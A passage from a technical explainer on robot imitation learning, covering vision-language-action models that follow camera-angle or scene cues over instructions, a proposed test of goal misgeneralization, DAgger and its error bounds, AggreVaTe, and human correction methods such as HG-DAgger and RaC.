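A rival method trained classifiers to distinguish the situations in failed runs from those in successful ones. It identified the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, as the cause and missed the background. As with the brake light, something that predicted the outcome was mistaken for its cause. But the experiment tested the policies only against a white background, so it doesn't show how the repaired policy would behave elsewhere. Tracing failures also requires someone to have already tested the robot in a situation where the cue misleads it.

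Larger models do not seem to discard bad demonstrations by themselves. For two other tasks, tying a rope around a cleat and tucking a bin under a shelf-like receptacle, fine-tuning π0 on the demonstrations selected for the small policy improved π0's performance too.

Generated images are an easy way to add variety to training data, but Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that mixing in too many can destabilize training. To choose the proportion before training, they extract features from the combined dataset and divide the features' mean by their standard deviation along the direction in which they vary most. When this ratio collapses, the mixture has lost its coherence. A mixture chosen this way improved success in unfamiliar conditions by over 54%. The result supports variety as a remedy, as long as the added images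 still show the robot's task faithfully.

### When the scene outweighs the instruction

A model can do well on standard tests while neglecting its instructions. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, mostly tests a model in the scenes it trained on, and many of those scenes have only one task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions. π0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of attempts, and another model, OpenVLA-OFT, in 69.1%. Success fell to about 10% for both models only in the group of tasks where the same scene is used for several goals.

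Fang and colleagues then wrote new instructions for the familiar scenes. π0.5 touched the object it was told to fetch in 30.8% of attempts and the object from the original training task in 65.6%. It completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the original task in 60.9%.

Part of the problem is a lack of skill, since some of the new tasks involved objects missing from the fine-tuning data. But removing the familiar object from one group of scenes raised π0.5's success on the new instructions from 24.4% to 54.4%. This suggests that the model could often follow the new instructions when the scene didn't contain a more familiar option.

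The strength of this tendency depends on the model as well as the training data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, each paired with its own camera angle (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, October 2026). When they swapped the angles, π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA went for the wrong object in 99% to 100% of attempts. SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0, never did, but it completed the right task only 10% of the time. Giving SmolVLA a different vision-language model that scored better on general benchmarks made it more prone to choosing the task by camera angle.

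The researchers looked for where in the network the camera angle overrides the instruction. They took h, the activity that generates the robot's actions, from a swapped test and compared it with two reference points from training. The first, c_task, shares the test's instruction, and the second, c_cue, shares its camera angle.

margin = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

A positive margin means that the activity is closer to what the camera angle suggests. Across 21 combinations of model and camera separation, the margin closely tracked how often a model carried out the wrong task, and it can be computed without a robot. The researchers then blocked information from the images or the instruction, one layer at a time. In all the models they examined, the images shifted the activity toward the wrong task in early layers. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to shift it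 back. In models prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

### Making the instruction the easier cue

Fang and colleagues intervene while the robot is working. They compute the action that the full model proposes and the action that a second policy proposes from the images alone, and then exaggerate the difference:

action = a_images + ω(a_full − a_images)

Setting ω to 1 changes nothing, while 1.5, the value used for π0.5, increases the instruction's effect by half. With ω at 1.5, π0.5 touched the right object in 46.3% of attempts, up from 30.8%, and its success rate rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. Raising ω further makes the arm less accurate.

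A few extra demonstrations sometimes helped more. In an experiment with a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and varied the number for the other tasks. Success at putting a cup in a basket rose from 0 out of 10 with no demonstrations to 8 out of 10 with two. Success at picking the rightmost of three identical cups reached only 2 out of 10.

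Gerigk and colleagues change the training instead. They add a classifier that predicts the task from the image features alone, and they train the image-processing part of the network to make those predictions fail. Wen and colleagues used a similar opponent against copied actions. Most models improved greatly. π0 stopped carrying out the wrong task, and its success on the swapped pairings rose from 0% to 48%. In a test on a real robot, a version of SmolVLA had to place a cup to the left or right. It followed the cup's color and the background in every swapped trial before the change in training, and the instruction in every swapped trial afterward.

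The method did not remove the misleading information. A simple classifier trained afterward could still identify the task from the images. The researchers think the instruction became the steadier guide because the image features kept changing during training. Reducing the network's attention to the images was not enough by itself, as π0 still carried out the wrong task in 68% of swapped attempts.

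π0.5 was harder to fix. The method worked in two of three training runs, and in the remaining run the model still chose the wrong task about 90% of the time. Its average success on the original pairings also fell, from 66% to 45%. The researchers had chosen the strength of the penalty partly by testing on swapped pairings. A developer who did not suspect the camera angle would have no such test to tune it on.

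Another approach is to have the policy predict what happens next, since doing this well should require attention to the objects that matter. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) tested this idea in a simulation much like that of Xing and colleagues. Predicting ordinary features of the coming images lowered the wrong-task score only from 0.73, for the plain model, to 0.65, and neither policy ever succeeded on swapped pairings. This makes sense because the next image comes from the same camera, so the camera angle helps to predict it.

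They therefore trained an encoder on pairs of clips that show the same events with different camera angles, backgrounds or lighting, so that it would produce the same summary for both clips. A policy that predicted this summary had a wrong-task score of 0.05 and succeeded in 58% of swapped attempts. On a real robot, the share of attempts that followed the instruction rose from 29.7% to 80.2%.

But on the real robot, the shortcut also disappeared without prediction. A version that learned the summary of the current scene instead of the future one followed the instruction in 83.3% of attempts, and neither version ever carried out the wrong task. Predicting the future seemed to help a little with new shadows, clutter and moving backgrounds, where the success rate was 82.0% with prediction and 77.2% without, but that gap is about as large as the reported uncertainty in each figure.

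People still had to decide which changes to the images should not matter. Changes in camera angle and lighting are safe to ignore. Background changes are a less clear case, because the background sometimes contains something the robot should respond to, such as a second book.

### How the newest models fare

Xing and colleagues point out that π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoid Open X-Embodiment. Their developers used more controlled data, fixing some factors and deliberately varying others. But after Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 on two tasks, both models followed the camera angle almost every time. π0.5 should have done much better than π0 if pooled data were the whole problem. Careful pretraining apparently offers little protection against a narrow dataset in fine-tuning, the stage that most users carry out themselves.

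These tests are harsh. A robot that had learned dozens of tasks in the same kitchen would need its instructions more than one that had learned two. Gerigk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such a setting. They also mention π0.7, a 2026 model with broader data and a revised design, but neither they nor Fang, Kim and their colleagues tested it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines the internal processing of π0.5 and of a newer model, GR00T N1.7. Its authors knew of no earlier systematic study of how such models internally process altered instructions. It is therefore unclear how much of the problem remains in the latest robots.

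### Is the wrong task a wrong goal?

A robot that is told to fetch a snack bag but competently fetches a tissue bag looks more like a case of goal misgeneralization than a frozen arm or a stopped car does. It probably meets Shah and colleagues' definition, because the model could do what it was told, at least in some cases, and its behavior is consistent with another task. To meet the obstacle criterion, the robot would also have to find another way to the tissue bag when something blocked it.

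Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, came fairly close to testing what goal such a robot pursues. They describe a model that puts a can of soup in a basket on command but drops it off the table when someone moves the basket five centimeters. To find out why, they recorded the model's internal activity during one task and wrote it into the action expert while the robot was looking at a different scene. If the activity represented something like "pick up the cup", the robot should have found the corresponding object in the new scene. Instead, π0.5 moved along the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rate was much lower for GR00T N1.5 (57.0%) and SmolVLA (52.1%), on a measure where 50% means that the motion resembled the old and new paths equally often.

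They repeated this on a real arm and moved the block 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm grasped once and then let go at the recorded position. If another block was there, the arm picked it up. Otherwise, it closed on nothing.

This is evidence that the activity encodes places rather than objects, but it is weaker evidence about how the robot normally behaves. The researchers overwrote late stages of the action expert at every step, so the network had little opportunity to react to what the cameras showed. The overwriting may therefore explain why the robot failed to correct for a displaced block.

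Real-robot trials by Fang and colleagues suggest that an unaltered policy can track an object rather than just return to a fixed spot. They moved the objects around at random between trials, and π0.5 still found the familiar one. When they asked for a cube that π0.5 had never seen in fine-tuning, it failed five times out of ten, and in four of those failures it went for the familiar cup instead. But a simple habit would also make the robot reach for a visible object wherever it was.

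None of these studies put an obstacle in front of the wrong object or took the object away after the robot had grasped it, and their measures would not have captured the robot's response if they had. Gerigk and colleagues record where the gripper is when it first closes, and Fang and colleagues record whether it touches an object. Both measures show where the arm goes first, but identifying the robot's goal requires knowing what it does next.

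The two-bag experiment could be extended to answer this. After training π0 as before, the experimenter would ask for the snack bag in the left view, so that the arm reaches for the tissue bag, and place a low wall between the arm and the tissue bag. The snack bag would stay within easy reach. In other trials, the experimenter would slide the tissue bag aside while the arm is reaching for it, or take it out of the gripper and put it behind the wall.

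The robot would need to know how to get around walls, because without that skill it would fail the test whatever its goal. The experimenter could teach this with other objects, but would have to film those demonstrations from a third position, because using the two original cameras might remove the shortcut, as the third object did for Xing and colleagues. As a control, the experimenter should also test the robot with the wall in place when the instruction and the camera angle both point to the tissue bag.

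| Goes around the wall when told to fetch the bag | Goes around the wall when only the camera angle points to the bag | What the robot has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Often | A wrong goal |
| Often | Rarely | A misplaced habit |
| Rarely | Rarely | Too little skill to tell |

Most current robots would probably end up in the last row, since a robot can't learn about walls from a few dozen demonstrations of an unobstructed reach. Until someone runs a test like this, "misplaced habit" is the better description. The ambiguous trials also support it. An arm that reaches for the empty space between two bags seems to be averaging two learned motions rather than pursuing either bag.

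That could change as robots learn to work around obstacles, even if the misleading cues stay the same.

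## DAgger: labeling the situations the learner reaches

A car that has learned to brake only when its brake light is on will eventually meet a pedestrian while the light is off. The recordings contain few examples of this situation, although the teacher would know what to do. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects more of them. The learner acts on its own, the teacher labels the situations the learner reached with the correct action, and the learner then trains on the old and new examples together.

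### How the algorithm works

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to work with ordinary supervised learning methods. Let πᵢ be the learner in round i, and βᵢ the teacher's share of control in that round.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π₁.
2. In round i, mix teacher and learner into one policy, βᵢπ_teacher + (1 − βᵢ)πᵢ. At each step, the teacher acts with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner acts.
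3. Run this mixed policy for several episodes.
4. Have the teacher label every situation in those episodes with the action it would take there, including the situations in which the learner was acting.
5. Add these pairs of situation and label to D.
6. Train the next learner, πᵢ₊₁, on everything in D.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for N rounds and keep the learner that does best in validation.

Usually β₁ = 1, so the first round is plain behavior cloning. In the simplest version, the learner has full control from the second round on. Its actions determine which situations enter the dataset, but they never serve as labels, so it doesn't learn to repeat its own mistakes.

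### Why the error grows linearly

The proof treats training as a game with N rounds. For simplicity, suppose the learner has full control in all of them.

1. In each round, the learner commits to a policy πᵢ. Its loss for the round is how often it disagrees with the teacher in the situations that πᵢ itself reaches.
2. After the last round, find the single policy that would have had the lowest average loss on all those situations. Call its loss ε. The learners' average loss exceeds this by some amount γ, known as the average regret.
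3. Training on all the data so far is a "no-regret" method, which means that γ shrinks toward zero as the rounds accumulate. This holds if the loss is strongly convex, or roughly bowl-shaped.
4. At least one of the learners does no worse than their average. That learner therefore disagrees with the teacher at a rate of at most ε + γ in the situations it reaches by itself.

To turn disagreements into costs, let the learner act for the first k steps of a task and the teacher for the rest. If k = 0, the total cost is the teacher's, and if k = T, it is the learner's. Raising k by one gives the learner one more decision, which is wrong with probability ε on average. Suppose a wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up all T decisions gives

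extra cost ≤ uTε

once γ is small enough to ignore. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to uT.

The guarantee does not cover most modern robot policies, because its proof requires a convex loss and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. The guarantee also depends on ε, the error of the best available policy across all the situations the learners encountered. If no available policy can match the teacher in all of them, ε stays large however many labels the teacher provides.

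### When a mistake can't be repaired

The number u is small if the teacher can easily repair any single mistake. If a gripper stops a centimeter short of a cup, the teacher might need five steps to open it and try again, so u is about 5. If the effects of a mistake halve with every step, u is at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, however long the task is. But if the robot knocks over a full cup, every remaining step may count as a failure, and u can be as large as T.

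With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound on the number of lost steps is:

| Worst cost of one mistake (u) | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 steps | 0.5 | 1 |
| All remaining steps | 10 | 40 |

The last row matches the quadratic bound for behavior cloning. DAgger helps little with the spilled cup, because the labels it collects after the spill only describe what to do with an empty cup and a wet counter. Preventing the spill would have required labels for the moment before it, which the original demonstrations may already cover.

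### Karts, Mario and a drone in the forest

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game like the one in Bagnell's example of compounding error. As in that example, a linear model learned to imitate a person's steering, here from screen images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labeled images. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier interactive method, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

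In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a cloned Mario that got pressed against one often stayed there. DAgger added those situations to the training data, labeled with the planner's actions for getting out. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, Mario covered an average distance of 2,980 per stage, out of about 4,250. The average was 3,030 when the planner's share of control halved each round instead of dropping immediately to zero. The researchers suspect that the immediate drop filled the early rounds with near-identical images of Mario stuck in one place.

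DAgger helps less when the learner's actions barely affect what it observes next. The same researchers trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time, with its previous guess as an extra input. DAgger raised its accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a 420-gram drone to dodge trees with a single forward-facing camera. Human pilots turn early, so their demonstrations contain no examples of the hard turn that a drone needs when it is already heading for a trunk. After the first round, the drone steered itself while a pilot indicated the correct turn with a joystick, which had no effect on the flight. The researchers ran three rounds in each of two areas:

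| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Density of trees | One per 12 × 12 m | One per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Drone's average distance per failure | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| Leaving out foliage and trees outside the camera's view | About 120 m | About 120 m |
| Pilot | Over 220 m without hitting a tree | About 80 m per failure |

Over 3.4 km of flights, the drone avoided more than 680 trees. In the dense forest, its performance got slightly worse after the second round, then improved considerably after the third. In the park, 29.3% of failures happened because the camera's view was too narrow. Typically the drone turned away from one tree and hit another beside it. More labels would not have solved this, because the second tree was not in the image the policy acted on.

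### Behavior cloning without the quadratic penalty

For over a decade, the standard argument for DAgger was that behavior cloning's error can grow with the square of the task's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the error doesn't have to grow this fast.

A policy that is wrong on 1% of the steps in a 100-step task might make one mistake in every run, or be wrong on every step in one run out of a hundred. If a mistake ruins the rest of the run, the policy could lose most of its steps in the first case but only 1% of them in the second. The quadratic bound has to allow for the first case because it starts from the average error per step. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of runs that contain any mistake.

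1. Let ρ be the probability that learner and teacher disagree at least once during a run. Until the first disagreement they are in exactly the same situations, so ρ is the same whichever of them is acting. Errors measured in the teacher's situations therefore carry over to the learner's.
2. A run that contains a disagreement costs at most R, the range of possible total rewards. The extra cost is therefore at most Rρ.
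3. The log loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the actions in a demonstration, which gives the log-probability of the whole sequence. Training on it fits entire runs, and this keeps ρ small.

If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, and the set Π of policies that the learner can choose from includes the teacher's, then n demonstrations guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

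extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, this bound is about 1.4% of R. If each step is worth at most one point, R = T, so the loss is at most 1.4 points on a 100-step task and 2.8 on a 200-step task. The bound grows linearly with the number of steps, and it doesn't require labels for the situations the learner reaches.

Foster and colleagues also prove that DAgger can't improve on this in general. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every mistake is easy to repair, yet every algorithm, interactive or not, has a loss at least proportional to T/n. If the teacher acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length, and interaction doesn't help in the worst case either.

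In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not make cloned policies noticeably worse. But the teacher was a neural network with the same architecture as the learner, so the learner could represent the teacher's policy. In a third task, closing sequences of brackets in the right order, the loss did grow as the sequences got longer, which the researchers attribute to the teacher's policy becoming more complex with length.

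### What is left for DAgger

A robot can rarely learn a human teacher's exact policy, if only because the person often knows things that the robot can't observe. If the best policy the robot can learn still disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of steps, the worst-case loss of ordinary cloning is proportional to RTε, which is again quadratic in T when R = T. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* explains that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove this kind of error.

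This may be why DAgger did so well with the karts, where a linear model had to imitate a human driver. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. When the learner was a linear classifier too simple to represent the teacher, DAgger clearly beat cloning. When the learner was a deep decision tree, the two methods improved at the same rate. For learners that can't represent the teacher, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) suggests that efficient offline methods are unlikely to avoid a penalty that grows with the length of the task, and leaves open the theoretical question of whether interactive methods can.

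The comparison also depends on how one counts the teacher's effort. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, so labeling a complete run counts the same as performing one. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels. Their variant of DAgger runs the learner, picks one situation at random from the run, asks for a single label and updates the policy immediately. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its loss over a run of T steps is at most about uT/N after N labels, against RT/N for behavior cloning with the same number. If a whole run is worth R = 100 points and a mistake loses at most u = 5, labeling a situation the learner reached can take up to about 20 times as much effort as recording an action and still be the better choice. If one mistake can lose all 100 points, the advantage disappears. With half as many labels, their method matched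 or beat cloning on several of four simulated movement tasks, each 1,000 steps long.

A robot study from September 2026, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, provides unusually direct evidence that the choice of situations to label matters as well as the number of labels. It compares policies for retrieving objects from clutter on 511 test scenes. Training on 26,373 labels from the teacher's situations gave a success rate of 66.7%, compared with 87.8% for the same number from the learner's situations. Increasing the teacher-only data to 111,555 labels raised the success rate to 78.8%, still well below 87.8%. Three rounds of DAgger, which also used 111,555 labels in total, reached 90.7%, and nearly all of the gain came in the first round.

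Recent theory shows that interaction can also help when teachers make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that with noisy teachers, the difficulty of learning offline can grow exponentially with the length of the task, while an interactive method's error grows at most polynomially. For example, if a teacher makes a mistake on 5% of steps and any mistake ends the useful part of a demonstration, only 0.6% of demonstrations get through 100 steps, so the data contain almost no late steps. A learner that acts for itself can ask the teacher about the same early situation several times, follow the majority of the answers and so reach later situations. Recoverability still matters in this newer work. The bound in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) depends on both how much the teacher's behavior varies and how much harm a single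 mistake does.

This is consistent with the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for continuous actions. With such actions, a learner disagrees at least slightly with the teacher in nearly every run, so a bound based on the share of runs with any disagreement is useless.

### Breaking false correlations

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that causal confusion is a form of covariate shift, in which case DAgger should help. A cue such as the brake light predicts the teacher's actions well until the learner's actions begin to control the cue.

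In the invented recording from earlier, a driver braked for ten frames at each of ten pedestrians, and "brake if the light is on" was wrong in only 20 of 1,000 frames. Suppose a car following this rule drives another 1,000 frames in a simulator and meets ten more pedestrians. It never brakes, so the light stays off, but the teacher labels 100 of the frames "brake." The rule is now wrong in 120 of 2,000 frames, while "brake if there is a pedestrian" is right in all of them.

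A more complicated false rule can survive this round. "Brake if there is a pedestrian or the light is on" is wrong only in the ten frames just after the original driver released the pedal, so it still fits 99.5% of the data. A car that follows it will stop for the first pedestrian and never move again. While stopped, the car collects the examples the data lacked, frame after frame with the light on, the road clear and the label "don't brake". DAgger can thus correct one false rule per round, as long as each rule leads the learner into situations where the teacher's labels contradict it.

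The Mario and drone results are encouraging because both policies learned to get past obstacles even though they received information about their own past actions, which might have led to the copycat problem. But neither study trained a version without this information, so we can't tell how much of a copycat problem DAgger had to overcome. De Haan and colleagues planted a misleading cue in their experiments, and DAgger eventually overcame it but needed far more labels than a targeted search did.

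DAgger helps much less with the bowl beside the cup. The learner's actions turn the brake light on and off, but the arm is unlikely to move the bowl to the far end of the counter, so the teacher's labels will agree with "go to the place just right of the bowl" in every round. The same is true of a camera angle that always goes with one instruction, and of the laptop in the middle of the counter. Someone has to move the bowl, the camera or the laptop before the labels can help.

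DAgger also does not look for such situations on its own. Foster and colleagues construct a task with one state that would immediately reveal which of two policies the teacher follows. An algorithm that sought out that state would need only a handful of episodes. Neither the teacher nor learners trained to imitate the teacher ever visit it, so DAgger does no better than cloning.

### Driving off the cliff

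Agreement with the teacher can also be a bad measure of success. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car on a road beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the teacher's advice is to keep the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate, so a learner that drives off the cliff can still agree closely with the teacher.

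Suppose the drive takes 100 steps. One learner stays on the road but disagrees with the teacher about small steering movements on ten steps. Another drives over the edge on the fifth step and agrees with the teacher about everything else. The first disagrees 10% of the time and the second 1%, so a method that minimizes disagreements would select the second. DAgger's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the bound allows the learner to lose nearly all the steps when u is close to 100. This can happen when the learner can't match the teacher everywhere, so training has to accept some errors to avoid others.

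The score is at fault, because it gives a fatal error the same weight as a trivial one. The car wouldn't have acquired the goal of driving off cliffs. By the obstacle criterion, a car with that goal would look for a gap in a guardrail.

Laskey and colleagues prove that a related problem can persist even with unlimited data. In their example, a policy can only choose "always left" or "always right" at three successive forks. Going left at the first fork is best, but a learner that starts with "always right" then reaches two forks where the teacher's label is "right." Every run therefore adds one "left" label and two "right" labels, so DAgger never changes the policy, while cloning from enough demonstrations finds "always left." The chance of starting with "always right" can shrink exponentially with the number of initial demonstrations, and a policy that could choose separately at each fork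 would not get stuck.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy, AggreVaTe, labels actions with their consequences:

1. Let the learner drive until a randomly chosen step.
2. At that step, try some action, which may differ from both the learner's and the teacher's choice.
3. Let the teacher finish the task, and record the total cost from that step on. This is the action's cost-to-go.
4. Add the situation, the action and its cost-to-go to the data, and train the learner to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

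Just before the edge, "straight on" would get a cost of about 95 and "turn left" a cost near 0, while two slightly different steering angles on a safe stretch of road would get nearly the same cost. Training therefore puts heavy weight on the decision at the edge and little on small steering differences elsewhere. The guarantee is again linear in T, but it is stated in terms of the cost of errors, so it no longer includes the factor u.

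Each run now yields one label instead of one per step, so a real robot needs many more runs to collect the same number of labels. Step 3 also requires either a simulator or a person's estimate of the cost, because trying some actions for real would be dangerous. And AggreVaTe needs a definition of cost, a difficulty that teaching by demonstration was supposed to avoid.

The labels can also be too optimistic, because they measure how well the task would go if the teacher took over. Suppose a skilled teacher needs 40 steps on a narrow road between two cliffs and 60 on a safe detour. AggreVaTe's labels favor the narrow road. If the learner can't stay on that road but could finish the detour in 65 steps, it is trained to make the wrong choice. Ross and Bagnell describe a variant that instead measures how well the learner itself would finish, which is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning.

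### People label poorly when they aren't in control

Both DAgger and its theory assume that the teacher can specify the action it would take in any situation. A planning program can do this, but people find it surprisingly hard.

In the drone experiments, the joystick didn't move the drone while the pilot was labeling, so the pilot couldn't see the effect of a command and tended to turn too far. The learner's performance could then degrade quickly as it copied these exaggerated turns. The researchers drew a line on the camera image to show roughly where each command would have taken the drone. The pilot also labeled late when the drone made turns that a human pilot would not have made, so the researchers replayed the video at a third of its speed. To prevent crashes, they let the pilot take over or force a landing, although this removed some of the situations that DAgger is meant to collect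 labels for.

Laskey and colleagues measured the problem with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then added 40 more to train one policy and labeled half-speed videos of 40 of the robot's own attempts to train another. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, while those trained partly on labels succeeded about 40% of the time.

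To find out why, the researchers asked five of the students to label videos of their own demonstrations, trying to reproduce the commands they had given. The correlation between label and command was 0.60 for rotating the arm but only 0.22 for extending it, so the labels were unreliable. The robot's failed attempts also led to situations that required complicated maneuvers, such as backing out and changing direction, which were harder to learn. The study can't separate these two causes, and with only two rounds of labeling it may have stopped before DAgger's advantage appeared. The 2026 clutter study found a large gain after one round, but that round added more than 30,000 labels.

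*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that sharing control step by step, as in DAgger's mixed policy, makes the robot oscillate because control switches constantly, and this makes it hard for a person to give good corrections. Labeling every step is also tiring, and *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) notes that fatigue can spoil the results. *Physical AI* concludes that more labels help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. A person who has to imagine driving is likely to give less accurate labels than one who is holding the wheel.

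## Correcting robots while they work

One way to get better labels is to let the person drive. In this method, called interactive correction, the person steers the car back if it heads for the edge of the road, and the system records the person's actions. A policy can then copy those actions as new demonstrations, or a planner can treat them as evidence about what the person wants and change its plan for the rest of the task.

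Suppose someone moves the bowl, and the robot still reaches beside it instead of toward the cup. A person notices the mistake, grabs the arm and guides it to the cup. A policy that copies the correction gains a few seconds of data showing the right movement. A planner would instead give more weight to being close to the cup. In both cases, the correction provides an example that the original recordings lacked, with the bowl in its new position.

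### One cycle of takeover and retraining

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, adapted DAgger so that a person decides when to take control. The name stands for "human-gated DAgger". They taught a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, and one cycle went as follows:

1. Train a first policy by behavior cloning, here on 10,000 recorded actions.
2. Let the policy drive while the person watches.
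3. When the person judges that the car is in danger, they turn the steering wheel, which gives them full control.
4. The person steers the car back to safety. Only during this time does the system record training data, pairing the policy's observations with the person's actions.
5. The person presses a button to return control to the policy.
6. After several drives, add the new data to the old, retrain on all of it and go back to step 2.

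The researchers ran five rounds of about 2,000 actions each. They compared the method with DAgger, which can switch control between the person and the policy at every step. In simulation, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the policy's share of control grew. The researchers suspect that the driver's labels got worse because the steering felt delayed.

They also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles, using five layouts. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger policy never left the road or collided. The researchers acknowledge that this is too little data to establish a difference.

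The researchers also used the takeovers to set a warning threshold. The policy consisted of several networks, and the researchers measured how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per meter as cars that started below it. A robot could use such a threshold to decide when to call for help. But low disagreement doesn't show that a policy is right, because networks that have all learned to steer by the same wrong cue may well agree with each other.

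Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where people can't recognize danger and react quickly. Even a quick driver leaves a gap in the data, because the system records nothing before the takeover. If the driver always steps in a second before a collision, the training data contains many emergency swerves and few examples of slowing down in time.

### Knowing when to stop correcting

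Beginners also have trouble deciding where a correction should end. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to teach a robot arm to restock a supermarket shelf. Fourteen of them had never taught a robot by demonstration. The arm had to grip a carton from above, lift it out of a box, set it on a table, grip it again from the side and put it on the shelf.

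Each participant guided the arm through the task once, watched the robot repeat it and grabbed the arm to correct mistakes. Participants often kept guiding the arm until the end of the task, although correcting just the faulty part would have been enough. Five mentioned this in their comments.

In a second version, participants divided the task into segments as they taught it, and could have the robot carry out the good segments before they redid a bad one. The average score rose from 51.1 to 65.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ten participants did better with segments, five did better without them and one did equally well either way. The share of trials with errors fell from 76% to about 55%. The robot used no cameras and needed only one demonstration, so the study is better evidence of how people correct robots than of what a large policy would learn from their corrections.

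### Rewinding before correcting

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave their teachers two rules. First, a person who takes over must move the robot back to a position familiar from the demonstrations, then complete the current step from there. Second, the attempt ends once that step is complete. If a hanger misses the collar of a shirt, for example, the person pulls it back and tries again instead of forcing it in from an awkward angle. To help the person find a familiar position, software shows on the camera image where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations.

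Backing up is easier to learn than inserting a hanger, because many starting positions will do. It also gives the policy more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A robot that succeeds 60% of the time with one attempt succeeds about 94% of the time with three. This calculation no longer applies if a failed attempt tears the shirt. Similarly, DAgger's guarantee is weak when the teacher can't repair a mistake.

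Ordinary demonstrations contain little of this behavior. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, and found recoveries in only 3.68% of episodes. After training on five hours of data that included recoveries and corrections, their two-armed robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Earlier projects with similar tasks had reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations and roughly 64% with 116 hours, but they used different robots and policies, so the comparison is approximate. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, the method needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations to match their performance, and it outperformed HG-DAgger.

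Policies from later rounds both backed up and succeeded more often. This is consistent with retries helping, though those policies had also trained on more data.

Recovery data also makes a policy more persistent. A robot that tries again after a failed grasp comes closer to meeting the obstacle criterion than one that closes its gripper on nothing and carries on. But a robot that has learned to fetch the wrong object may also retry until it gets that object. Hu and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

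### Combining corrections with practice

Copying corrections makes no use of what the robot did by itself, apart from attempts that succeeded without help. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, add reinforcement learning to make use of the rest. They work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and their model is a successor to π0.5. Their method has five steps:

1. The robot attempts a task many times. In some attempts, an expert watches and can take over by teleoperation. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
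2. A second network learns to estimate a value V for each situation. This is minus the number of steps left until success, or a large negative number if the attempt is going to fail.
3. For each action, the system compares the value before it with the value N steps later. The action's advantage is V(later) − V(before) − N.
4. The policy trains on all the data, with an extra input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative relative to a threshold. Corrections always count as positive.
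5. When the robot works, this input is set to positive.

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has an estimated 100 steps left. If the estimate ten steps later is 80, the advantage is −80 + 100 − 10 = 10. If the robot fumbles and the estimate is 110, the advantage is −20. The policy still trains on the fumble, but learns to associate it with a negative input.

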